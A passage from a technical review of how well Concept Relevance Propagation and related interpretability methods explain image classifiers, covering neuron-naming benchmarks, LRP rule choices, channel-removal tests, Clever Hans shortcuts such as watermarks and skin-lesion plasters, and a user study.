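A high CoSy score is good evidence that a name isn't too broad but weak evidence that it isn't too narrow. In the dog example, all the generated poodles would make the channel fire, so "poodle" would have an AUC close to 1. Only about half of the generated dogs would make it fire. If the other half activated the channel no more than control pictures do, "dog" would score about 0.75, and "animal" about 0.55. CoSy would correctly give "animal" a low score but would score "poodle" above "dog", even though 60 of the channel's 100 firings are on dogs other than poodles.

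*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that CoSy's two scores fail the missing labels test. A better metric wouldn't be enough, because the control photographs may contain unlabelled dogs. One remedy the paper suggests is to combine two tests, using generated pictures to find names that are too broad and having raters look at top pictures to find names that are too narrow.

Dreyer and colleagues used a similar test for SemanticLens. They generated 40 pictures for every label on a list and measured how strongly each set activated a channel. A name scores 1 if its pictures activate the channel more than those for any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. These are the averages for 200 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16:

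| Source of the labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco (531 labels, many for parts of objects) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Broden (1,344 labels) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

All three methods did much better than chance, but none reached 0.5 on Broden. For many channels, pictures of another label on the list activated the channel considerably more than pictures of the chosen one. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helped SemanticLens with object parts, which take up little of a picture. They also acknowledge that SemanticLens is weak on VGG networks when the list of labels is long. Channels with several meanings may be one reason, since averaging the embeddings of clocks and cauliflowers could give a result close to neither.

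Researchers still use CoSy. *LINE* (2026) describes the benchmark's three steps and presents a method that uses a language model to name neurons over several rounds. Like CoSy, the method generates pictures of concepts. This creates a risk like the one with INVERT, because a name could do well in both the method and the benchmark if the channel responds to some quirk of generated pictures.

### How stable a name is

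A name that depends on which pictures happened to be in the dataset isn't much use. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* examines how large a dataset has to be to avoid this. It defines a neuron's concept as the candidate concept whose presence is most similar to the neuron's activations across all the pictures that might occur. Researchers can measure this similarity only on a sample, so the candidate that scores highest there may not be the best one overall.

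The paper proves a limit on how much worse it can be. Suppose there are C candidate names and n pictures, drawn independently at random from the pictures that might occur. If similarity means accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured similarity is within

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. The winner is therefore at most 2r worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 pictures and a probability of 95%, r is about 0.01, so the winner's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best.

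This offers little reassurance, because accuracy is the metric on which "poodle" scored higher than "dog". For the overlap score, n counts only the pictures that make the channel fire or fit the name. In the dog example, that is 200 pictures for "dog" and 100 for "poodle", however many others the dataset contains. The margins are about 16 and 23 percentage points, too wide to establish that an overlap of 50% is really better than one of 40%. Reducing both to five points would take about twenty times as many pictures.

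The guarantee also covers only the choice among the candidate names. If the right name isn't on the list, the chosen name can be close to the best candidate and still describe the channel poorly. Nor does the guarantee apply if the network is later used on a different kind of picture from those in the sample.

To measure stability, the researchers made 100 new versions of a dataset by drawing pictures from it at random, allowing repeats, until each version was as large as the original. They then named each neuron once using each version. The table shows how often a neuron received its most common name, averaged over neurons, and in brackets how many names were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

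| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% (3.1) | 79% (2.1) |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 51% (5.9) | 91% (1.3) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% (5.6) | 28% (7.0) |

CLIP-Dissect's top-ranked name for a neuron in the vision transformer thus changed about half the time. Some of these changes are probably harmless, because a list of names can contain near-synonyms. In a separate test with 100 to 50,000 pictures, one neuron's names included "slogan" and "signage", which are at least related. Another's included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", the last of which would lead a reader to quite different conclusions.

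All 100 versions came from the same dataset, so they differed from each other much less than photographs of birds differ from ImageNet. The percentages probably overstate how often a name would still fit if the dataset changed.

The paper recommends reporting a set of names instead of one, starting with the most common name and adding others until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. The set can then miss the right name only if that name won at most five runs. The paper turns this into a guarantee, provided that the right name is on the list and its true similarity beats every other candidate's by a fixed margin. These conditions are least likely to hold where the guarantee would help most, such as when two candidates fit almost equally well. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same pictures.

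### What a good score leaves open

All of these tests measure whether a name predicts when a channel fires. In a CRP explanation, the name must also describe what the network uses the channel for, which may be different. For example, channel 55 responds most to green, but the bird classifier uses it mostly for yellow. "Green" would probably score better than "yellow" on CoSy, but "yellow" is more useful for explaining how the network classified a yellow bird.

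RelMax chooses pictures by relevance, so a name based on a RelMax gallery partly describes how the network uses the channel. If the name then does badly on an activation test, it may be wrong, or it may describe the channel's use well but not what activates it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls descriptions of what activates a neuron input-based and descriptions of its use output-based, and suggests that a full account of a neuron may need one of each. Its own tests cover only input-based descriptions.

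Work on language models has begun to test whether a description fits both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. *FADE* (2025) gives each description four scores, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which also uses these scores, explains how to compute them. To score clarity, a language model writes text to match the description, and the researcher checks whether the text activates the feature. To score responsiveness and purity, a language model rates how well existing texts match the description, and the researcher compares the ratings with the activations. To score faithfulness, the researcher amplifies the feature or switches it off, lets the model under study write, and checks how well the new text matches the description.

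*FADE* reports that methods relying on a single score often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Descriptions improved with larger language models and more example texts. An image classifier doesn't generate text, so the nearest equivalent of the faithfulness score would be to change a channel's activation and see which category scores rise or fall.

Another test is to change the picture. After finding the channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people in the ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When a picture contained only one of them, its "ox" score was almost always lower than that of a real ox picture (an AUC above 0.98). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. A reader who saw "palm tree" in an explanation could easily overestimate how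 much a palm tree alone affects the "ox" score, even if the name fits its channel.

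## Whether relevance scores measure what the model uses

According to premise 4, a channel's relevance measures how much the network used the channel in a decision. But "used" can refer to at least three different quantities:

- **Relevance** is the share of the output score that a backward rule assigns to the channel.
- **The gradient** is the rate at which the output changes when the channel's activation changes slightly.
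- **The effect of removal** is how far the output falls when someone sets the channel to zero.

### Where the three quantities differ

If the small network from earlier, in which h₁ and h₂ both have an activation of 3, instead has the output ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 8), its output is ReLU(6 + 3 − 8) = 1. The basic LRP rule gives h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of 3, and the bias absorbs −8. Removing h₁ gives ReLU(3 − 8) = 0 and removing h₂ gives ReLU(6 − 8) = 0, so removing either one lowers the output by 1.

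| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 6 | 3 |
| Relevance, z⁺-rule (ignoring the negative bias) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fall in the output when removed | 1 | 1 |

Both relevance rules satisfy conservation, and both assign h₁ twice as much relevance as h₂, although the network's output depends equally on the two. Conservation guarantees that the relevance scores sum to the output, but not that they measure causal effects.

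In ReLU networks, relevance under the basic rule is the activation multiplied by the gradient, here 3 × 2 for h₁ and 3 × 1 for h₂. It therefore equals the fall in output we would predict if the gradient stayed constant as the activation dropped to zero. In the example the gradient doesn't stay constant. The output reaches 0 when h₁ has dropped from 3 to 2.5, and lowering h₁ further changes nothing. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes Ablation-CAM, a heat map method that avoids this problem by removing each channel and using the average slope over the whole interval, which here is 1/3 for both h₁ and h₂.

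A channel's relevance equals the drop in output from removing it when the output is a weighted sum of the channels. With the original output, 2h₁ + h₂ = 9, removing h₁ lowers the output by exactly its relevance of 6. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a general version of this result. For concepts taken from a network's second-to-last layer, multiplying activations by gradients is an optimal way to rank them on tests that delete or insert concepts, as are several occlusion-based methods. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is close to this case, because only an averaging step and one fully connected layer follow it. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLUs above its last convolutional layer, so the agreement has to be tested there.

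Removing channels one at a time can also miss what the network uses. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂) and both activations are 1. The output is 1, and removing either channel leaves it at 1 because the other is enough. The gradient and relevance of both channels are also 0. But removing both channels lowers the output to 0. Similarly, if twenty channels respond to fur, removing them one at a time could suggest that the network doesn't rely on fur.

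Which quantity matters depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who plans to switch a channel off needs to know the effect of removing it. Someone who wants to know how the network arrived at a score of 9 may be satisfied with a division of that score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of such methods, lists causal misinterpretation among their common failures, which occurs when people draw causal conclusions that a method doesn't support. "The network classified this as a dog in large part because of the fur" is a causal claim, so to support it, CRP needs evidence that relevance scores match the effects of removal well enough in practice.

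### Heat maps that ignore the upper layers

The main criticism of LRP is that some of its rules produce nearly the same heat map whatever the later layers contain. If so, those maps can't explain the model's decision, because the later layers make that decision.

The criticism began with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat map at each step. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change. Plain gradients passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

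In maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues point out that, without biases, the ε-rule is equivalent to this method. A reader who looks only at which pixels are bright could therefore mistake an ε-rule map of a randomized network for a real explanation, although its signed values would differ from those for the trained network.

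In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to many more backward rules, including the z⁺-rule. They also found a bug in the earlier experiment that had made Guided Backpropagation look even less sensitive than it is, but the method still failed their version of the test.

In their most telling experiment, they left the network unchanged and computed two heat maps for each of 200 ImageNet pictures, one for the correct category and one for a random category. They compared the two maps with SSIM, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 under the z⁺-rule and similar rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for other methods. For one picture, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

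### Why positive contributions blur together

The z⁺-rule passes down only positive shares, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. We explain "cat" by starting with all the relevance on one neuron, and "dog" by starting with all of it on the other.

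| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters. Real networks use different percentages in every layer, but Sixt and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under fairly general conditions. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting list into the same pattern, varying only in overall size.

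Negative shares can keep the two lists from converging. If one neuron passed on 150% and −50% of its relevance, and the other −50% and 150%, the lists would be (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) after two layers and would keep moving apart. The values also grow with every layer, which helps explain why rules that keep the categories distinct tend to produce noisy maps.

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started backward passes from random relevance values and computed the cosine similarity between the results. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. A common LRP variant still converged even though it includes negative contributions, weighting them by 1 and positive ones by 2.

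### What the defenders of LRP reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. Some of them developed LRP, and two of those developers also worked on CRP, so they have a stake in the result, but readers can check their arguments.

Two kinds of test give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants. These methods did badly in tests that randomized the network. But when researchers blurred the pixels that each method ranked highest, the same methods predicted the fall in the output clearly better than gradients did.

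The randomization test favors noisy maps. Binder and colleagues prove that SSIM, a similarity measure used in the test, is lowest in expectation when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random dots would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and they may pass the test partly because of this.

Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake relevant, so a good map should leave it blank before and after randomization. Channels with large activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the next layer's weights are random, and the stronger group's contribution is positive, then the chance that the weaker group contributes more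 is at most about 3% by Binder and colleagues' formula. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry information around it. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the output scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too.

Other work supports the warning about rankings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the random weights are drawn, although methods that leave gradients unmodified were consistently sensitive to randomization.

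Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They want to use the test only as a yes-or-no check, without treating a bigger change as a better result. That seems right. But their reply doesn't answer the objection based on comparing maps for different categories, which involves no randomized network. The lake should be blank for both "cat" and "dog", but that doesn't explain why the rest of the maps should look the same too. SSIM's poor handling of noise doesn't help their case much either, because the problem here is that the maps are too similar.

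A map that barely depends on the category can still predict the effect of covering pixels. Sixt and colleagues observe that pictures in standard datasets usually contain only one kind of object. In a picture of a single dog, a map of the most active features will mostly mark the dog, and covering the dog lowers the "dog" score. The map could therefore do well on this test without containing anything specific to "dog". It would be much less useful for a picture of a cat next to a dog.

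*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as representations of the input information that the network used, not as scores for the inputs. If this is correct for the rules used in CRP, it is harder to justify adding up the pixel values in a region, as a concept atlas does, than looking at the pattern they form.

### Which parts of a CRP explanation are affected

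The rules above a channel's layer determine its relevance score, while those below determine only how its conditional heat map spreads that score over the pixels. The criticism therefore affects some parts of an explanation more than others.

Achtibat and colleagues computed the LRP maps in their user study with the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers.

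| Part of the explanation | Rules that the relevance passes through | Exposure to the blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Channel scores in the last convolutional layer | ε only | Little or none |
| Channel scores in lower layers | ε, then z⁺ | Grows with every layer |
| Tracing a channel to the layer below | One layer of z⁺ | Small |
| Conditional heat map | z⁺ from the channel down to the pixels | Strong for channels in late layers |

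RelMax galleries are as open to this criticism as the channel scores they are based on. The "fur" score for the dog photograph is fairly safe from it, because channel 274 is in the last convolutional layer. Most layers in a ResNet are less protected, because a ResNet has only one fully connected layer.

Sixt and colleagues tested similar combinations. In VGG-16, randomizing the fully connected layers changed how strongly the heat maps marked each area, but not the details within it. In ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem at all.

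This suggests that conditional heat maps may be almost the same for two late channels that are active in the same place, such as one for fur texture and one for brown, even if the channels respond to different details. Channels that are active in different places, such as one for the eye and one for the coat, should still have different maps. This is a prediction from the results of Sixt and colleagues, who didn't test masked backward passes.

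The criticism doesn't apply to explanations that use the basic rule or, in practice, the ε-rule with a small constant throughout. Those have the problems of gradients instead. The γ-rule lies in between, since it approaches the z⁺-rule as the extra weight on positive contributions grows. Binder and colleagues used it in VGG-16 with a weight that shrank from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. Such a setting may not avoid the blurring, since the variant with weights of 2 and 1 didn't.

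### Switching channels off in order of relevance

The tests above all concern pixel heat maps. The most direct evidence about channel scores is an experiment in which Achtibat and colleagues removed channels from VGG-16 in order of relevance.

They took 250 random ImageNet pictures and considered only confident predictions. For each prediction, they ranked a layer's channels by relevance, set them to zero one by one, most relevant first, and recorded how much of the original output was left. These are the averages for the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels.

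| Percentage | Top channels that hold this much of the positive relevance | Top channels whose removal lowers the output by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

They then removed channels in the opposite order. The output stayed above 15% of its original value until only four channels were left. Some of the channels removed early had negative relevance, so removing them raised the output and offset later losses. The very large difference between the two orders is still good evidence that relevance identifies the channels this network depends on.

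The sizes of the scores match the effects of removing channels less well. The top 14 channels hold well under 85% of the positive relevance, but removing them eliminates 85% of the output. The ReLU example shows how this can happen. Removing h₂, which has a third of the positive relevance, eliminates the whole output because what remains is too small to overcome the negative bias. A channel with 5% of the relevance may therefore account for much more than 5% of the output, or less if other channels can replace it.

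The experiment also removes channels cumulatively, so it shows that the top 14 matter as a group, but the result would look much the same if the third channel on the list were redundant. Testing the channels individually takes little compute for a single picture. Someone can switch off each of the ten channels in an explanation separately, rerun only the layers above, and report the fall in the output next to that channel's relevance.

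### Comparing relevance with simpler scores

A ranking can pass this test and still be no better than a simpler one. Dreyer and colleagues compared several ways of ranking channels when they introduced L-CRP, the version of CRP for segmentation and object detection. For 100 predictions, they removed channels in several layers in the order of each ranking and measured how much the output fell. The table gives their summary scores. Higher is better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

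| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ε-rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| Relevance, γ-rule | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Relevance, z⁺-rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| GradCAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

GradCAM is a common heat map method based on averaged gradients. Ranking channels by activation did worst for every network. This result supports CRP's basic argument that a channel can be active without affecting the output, especially in pictures with several objects, where the most active channels may be responding to a different object.

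The case for relevance over gradients is weaker. The ε-rule was clearly better than the gradient methods for the two YOLO detectors and barely better for UNet, but both gradient methods beat every LRP rule for DeepLabV3+. Dreyer and colleagues also ran the reverse test, starting with every channel at zero and restoring the top-ranked ones. The results were similar, except that the γ-rule was best for YOLOv6. The z⁺-rule came last among the LRP rules in both tests for every network, except when channels were restored in YOLOv6, where it beat the ε-rule.

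Dreyer and colleagues explain that gradients and the ε-rule capture the effect of small changes well, so they often do best when only a few channels have been removed. The γ-rule and z⁺-rule often do better after many have been removed. Predicting what would happen without one channel is closer to the case where only a few are removed.

Newer comparisons don't settle which score is best. *NeurFlow* (2025) scored neurons in a ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet by their importance for a neuron in a higher layer. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, gave higher correlations than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They did about as well as Gradient Shap, a related method. This test measures one hidden neuron's influence on another, not on the final decision, but using CRP to trace a channel to the layer below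 involves the same kind of claim.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found in *RelP* that LRP predicted the effects of a language model's components much better than plain gradients did. They used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to predict who receives it. To measure a component's real effect, they used activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with the one from a version of the sentence in which the two people have swapped roles. They then tried to predict the effects without patching, by multiplying the change in activation by either the gradient or a coefficient from LRP.

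For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward blocks, gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, while LRP had one of 0.956. LRP also did better than gradients across seven other models, though it helped less with attention blocks. This is the strongest evidence that relevance can track a causal effect inside a network.

This result doesn't transfer easily to CRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added up the scores within each component, so they didn't test single neurons in this experiment. LRP's advantage also probably came largely from its special rules for attention, normalization and smooth activation functions, where gradients are unreliable. A ReLU network like VGG-16 has none of these operations, so LRP's basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient.

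Gradients also don't always fail in language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and removed the top ones. On one set of prompts, the remaining confidence was 0.28 with a gradient ranking and 19.77 with a random one. Finding the most important components may be easier than predicting the size of every component's effect, so a score can succeed at one and fail at the other. CRP scores must do both, because CRP reports percentages as well as a ranking.

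### Whether a conditional heat map marks the right place

A channel's score could be accurate while its heat map highlights the wrong pixels. A user might then see that "fur" mattered but look for it in the wrong part of the picture.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this with the context score, which is the share of a channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object. If the heat map is right, a channel with a high context score should be sensitive to changes in the background. The researchers replaced or partly covered the background with noise or a plain colour in eight ways, and measured how much the relevance of each of a category's 50 most relevant channels changed.

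| Source of the context score | Correlation with background sensitivity | Typical error (percentage points, range over four networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional heat map | 69.4% | 15.7–19.8 |
| Relevance on the channel's own grid | 66.8% | 16.9–21.9 |
| Activation on the channel's own grid | 65.1% | 35.5–47.6 |
| GradCAM | 24.7% | 23.1–27.8 |

Conditional heat maps did best, so they are a reasonable guide to whether a channel responded to the object or its surroundings. But they did only slightly better than the channel's own coarse relevance grid, which requires no backward pass below the channel. That part of the backward pass is the most exposed to blurring by the z⁺-rule. Most of the correct information about location seems to come from where relevance arrives in the grid.

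The test can't show whether the finer detail is accurate. A map that marked a dog's ear when the channel had responded to its nose would get the same context score as a correct one, since the ear and nose are both on the dog. The sensitivity measure is also based on relevance, so an error in the channel scores could affect both sides of the comparison. A stricter test would check whether covering the pixels the map marks lowers the channel's activation more than covering other parts of the same object.

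### How much the rule and the layer matter

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that researchers should justify, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* cites an earlier analysis that found no single ideal rule. Even one setting within a rule can change the scores. In the ReLU example, adding a constant of 1 to the denominator under the ε-rule would halve the relevances of h₁ and h₂ to 3 and 1.5.

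For ordinary heat maps, *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares two versions of each rule, one tuned to mark the object and the other to predict what happens when pixels are changed. With the ε-rule, the highest-scoring pixel was on the object 77.5% of the time in the first version and 69.9% in the second, though the second did better when many pixels were changed. A combination built around the γ-rule did better on both tests and was less sensitive to tuning. Its highest-scoring pixel was on the object 84.2% of the time in the first version and 83.4% in the second, compared with 55.6% for plain gradients.

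The best rule for a heat map may therefore not be the best rule for scoring a channel. In the L-CRP tests, the ε-rule usually ranked channels better than the γ-rule. A channel's score depends only on the layers above it, and the shape of its heat map depends only on the layers below it, so a researcher could use the ε-rule above the channel and the γ-rule below. They would have to make this choice separately for each layer being explained.

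Dreyer and colleagues recommend the γ-rule as a compromise because the ε-rule's scores vary more between pictures of the same category. For DeepLabV3+, the variation was 0.65% under the ε-rule, 0.28% under the γ-rule and 0.19% under the z⁺-rule. They interpret high variation as noise, but some of it could reflect real differences in what the network uses, because it may recognise one bus by its wheels and another by its windows. A rule that smooths out relevance scores would reduce both the noise and these real differences.

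Lower layers are harder to explain under any of these rules. Scores from gradients and the ε-rule vary most there, while scores from the z⁺-rule have blurred over more layers. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found that they had to remove more of the top channels in lower layers to reduce the output by the same amount. They suggest that many categories share simple features such as edges and that some of these features can replace one another.

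Some layers have little effect on a network's output. In a ResNet, relevance can bypass a layer through a skip connection, so Achtibat and colleagues compared a layer that received over half of the relevance on average with one that received less than 1%. Removing channels from the first layer had a large effect, but the network kept more than 80% of its confidence on average after every channel was removed from the second. CRP would still produce a ranked list of concepts for the second layer. If the list gave their shares as percentages of that layer's own relevance, a reader couldn't tell from it that the network's output hardly depended on any of them.

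## What people can find with these explanations

The fifth premise is that people who read a CRP explanation form more accurate beliefs about the network. Achtibat and colleagues support it with several cases where they found something unexpected about a network, and with an experiment on people with no special training.

### The watermark on the safe

The photograph of a safe mentioned earlier has a watermark across the middle. A watermark has nothing to do with safes, but it helps a network classify them if many training pictures of safes carry one. Researchers call such accidental cues Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

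Using the regional ranking described earlier, the researchers identified channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 in the tenth of 13 convolutional layers (features.30 in the software) of a VGG-16 with batch normalization. They used RelMax to link these channels to written characters. The ActMax examples for the same channels showed only thin white lines and gave no hint of watermarks.

To find out how much the watermark mattered, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels with the most relevance inside it to zero, one after another, and tracked the network's confidence in its four highest-scoring categories. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but did not decide the classification. The researchers conclude that the network works correctly on pictures without watermarks. One photograph can't establish this, because another photograph of a safe might contain fewer other clues.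 Other channels may also have encoded part of the watermark, so painting over it in the picture would have been a more direct test.

The researchers got a more impressive result by searching in the other direction, for the categories in which channel 361 was most relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of mops, screws and mosquito nets, as well as in the pictures of whistles and can openers mentioned earlier. The writing is so faint that people checking the dataset could easily miss it, but channel 361's heat maps marked it clearly. An ordinary heat map could have drawn attention to the watermark on the safe, but it wouldn't have led anyone to the watermarks in these other categories.

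Because the network also uses this channel for puma whiskers and spider webs, Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network only for the affected categories instead of deleting the channel.

### Swimming trunks and plasters

The same kind of test gave a different result for a picture of a man in swimming trunks standing in water. The five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer of an ordinary VGG-16 represented his upper body, skin and hair, and the water, but none seemed to represent the trunks. When the researchers switched off the channels that were most relevant on his skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" dropped quickly. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, though bare skin is a fairly sensible clue. Relying on it would mostly cause trouble when nobody is wearing the trunks, such as in a picture of a shop rack.

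A more serious case involves a VGG-16 trained to classify skin lesions on ISIC 2019, a dataset in which many pictures contain colourful plasters. Using CRP, the researchers found a channel for colourful plasters in the last convolutional layer and one for yellow in the first layer. They then copied the activations for a plaster from one picture into 160 pictures without plasters. On average, the score for a benign mole rose the most, and the score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, fell the most. In 25 other pictures, they replaced a plaster's activations with those for plain skin, which lowered the benign score. Either change could be enough to alter the diagnosis, so a plaster next to a melanoma might lead the network to classify the melanoma as harmless.

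This is good evidence that the network uses plasters. It doesn't show that the plaster channel alone carries this information, because the researchers copied the activations of every channel in the plaster's region. But someone deciding whether to trust the network mainly needs to know that it uses plasters.

### An experiment with a black border

In all these cases, the people reading the explanations had invented the method. To test whether others benefit, Achtibat and colleagues recruited 125 people in September 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

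The researchers trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, they added a thick black border to training pictures from 30 random categories, so the border became a clue to the category. For the second, they added it to pictures from every category, so it carried no information. Cropping the border from the test pictures lowered the first network's output by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%, which confirmed that only the first relied on it.

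Each participant saw explanations from one method for 14 pictures with borders, seven from each network, and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. Each method had 25 participants. The table gives their accuracy, their self-rated confidence, and their ratings of the explanations' clarity.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
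| GradCAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP, based on Shapley values | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases in which it hardly mattered. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for GradCAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is about as good as guessing.

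Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 participants per method so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they kept adding people until the differences became significant, the reported significance is overstated, but that alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 17 points.

The participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. CRP received the lowest rating for clarity, perhaps because its explanations contain so much information. Non-experts did use them successfully for this task, but the low rating fits poorly with Fraunhofer HHI's claim that non-experts can readily interpret them.

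An older experiment had similar results for heat maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, 50 people looked at heat maps and judged whether a network relied more on an object or on a caption printed in the picture. They were right 52% of the time, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead. That task is much easier, since TCAV directly gives the importance of each named concept.

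### What the labels may have given away

In the border experiment, participants given CRP explanations saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer, each with a heat map, the relevant part of the picture, example pictures and a suggested label. The other groups saw only a heat map. MILAN, one of the automatic naming methods described earlier, generated the labels, and Achtibat and colleagues refined them where they thought it necessary.

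The researchers knew about the border when they did this. If a label mentioned a dark frame or edge, a participant could have answered correctly just by reading it. The experiment shows that the full CRP explanation worked better than a heat map, but not which part of it helped. CRP is built on LRP, so the 24-point gap between them probably comes from the extra material rather than from a better way of computing relevance. A group that saw only the labels would have shown how much of the gap came from the labels.

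The participants also knew which artifact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that differences in technical training may also have affected the results. Since the border is always at the edge of the picture, a participant could answer "yes" whenever a heat map marked the edges, without understanding what any channel responded to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would correctly interpret a channel for fur or dots.

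Someone who already suspects an artifact can also test for it more simply, by removing the border and seeing whether the output changes. The researchers used this test themselves to establish the right answers.

### Explanations that are hard to read

Achtibat and colleagues give three examples of explanations they found challenging to interpret, including the koala described earlier and a lamp shade classified by VGG-16. For the lamp shade, two of the five most relevant channels seemed to respond to a brushy pattern and warm colours, another perhaps to the texture of the lamp's lower edge, and a fourth perhaps to the edge itself. The heat maps were too vague to confirm these interpretations.

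The third example is a Gray Catbird classified by a ResNet. Two channels clearly responded to the bird's grey colour. Two others may have represented particular kinds of bird head. The last seemed to respond to both grey birds and straight lines, since many of its examples had long, straight beaks. All the example pictures were of birds, which probably made the channels harder to tell apart.

Three hand-picked examples don't show how common such explanations are. But the people who struggled with them knew the method better than anyone. A less experienced reader might settle on a plausible but wrong name and never notice the mistake.

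*ConEx* (2026) describes a more direct way to test whether people understand concepts. 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words, so that the researchers could measure how similar their descriptions were. High agreement would show that most people see the same thing in a gallery, though they could all be wrong in the same way. For example, if the rods in a gallery all happen to be wooden, most people will probably mention wood.

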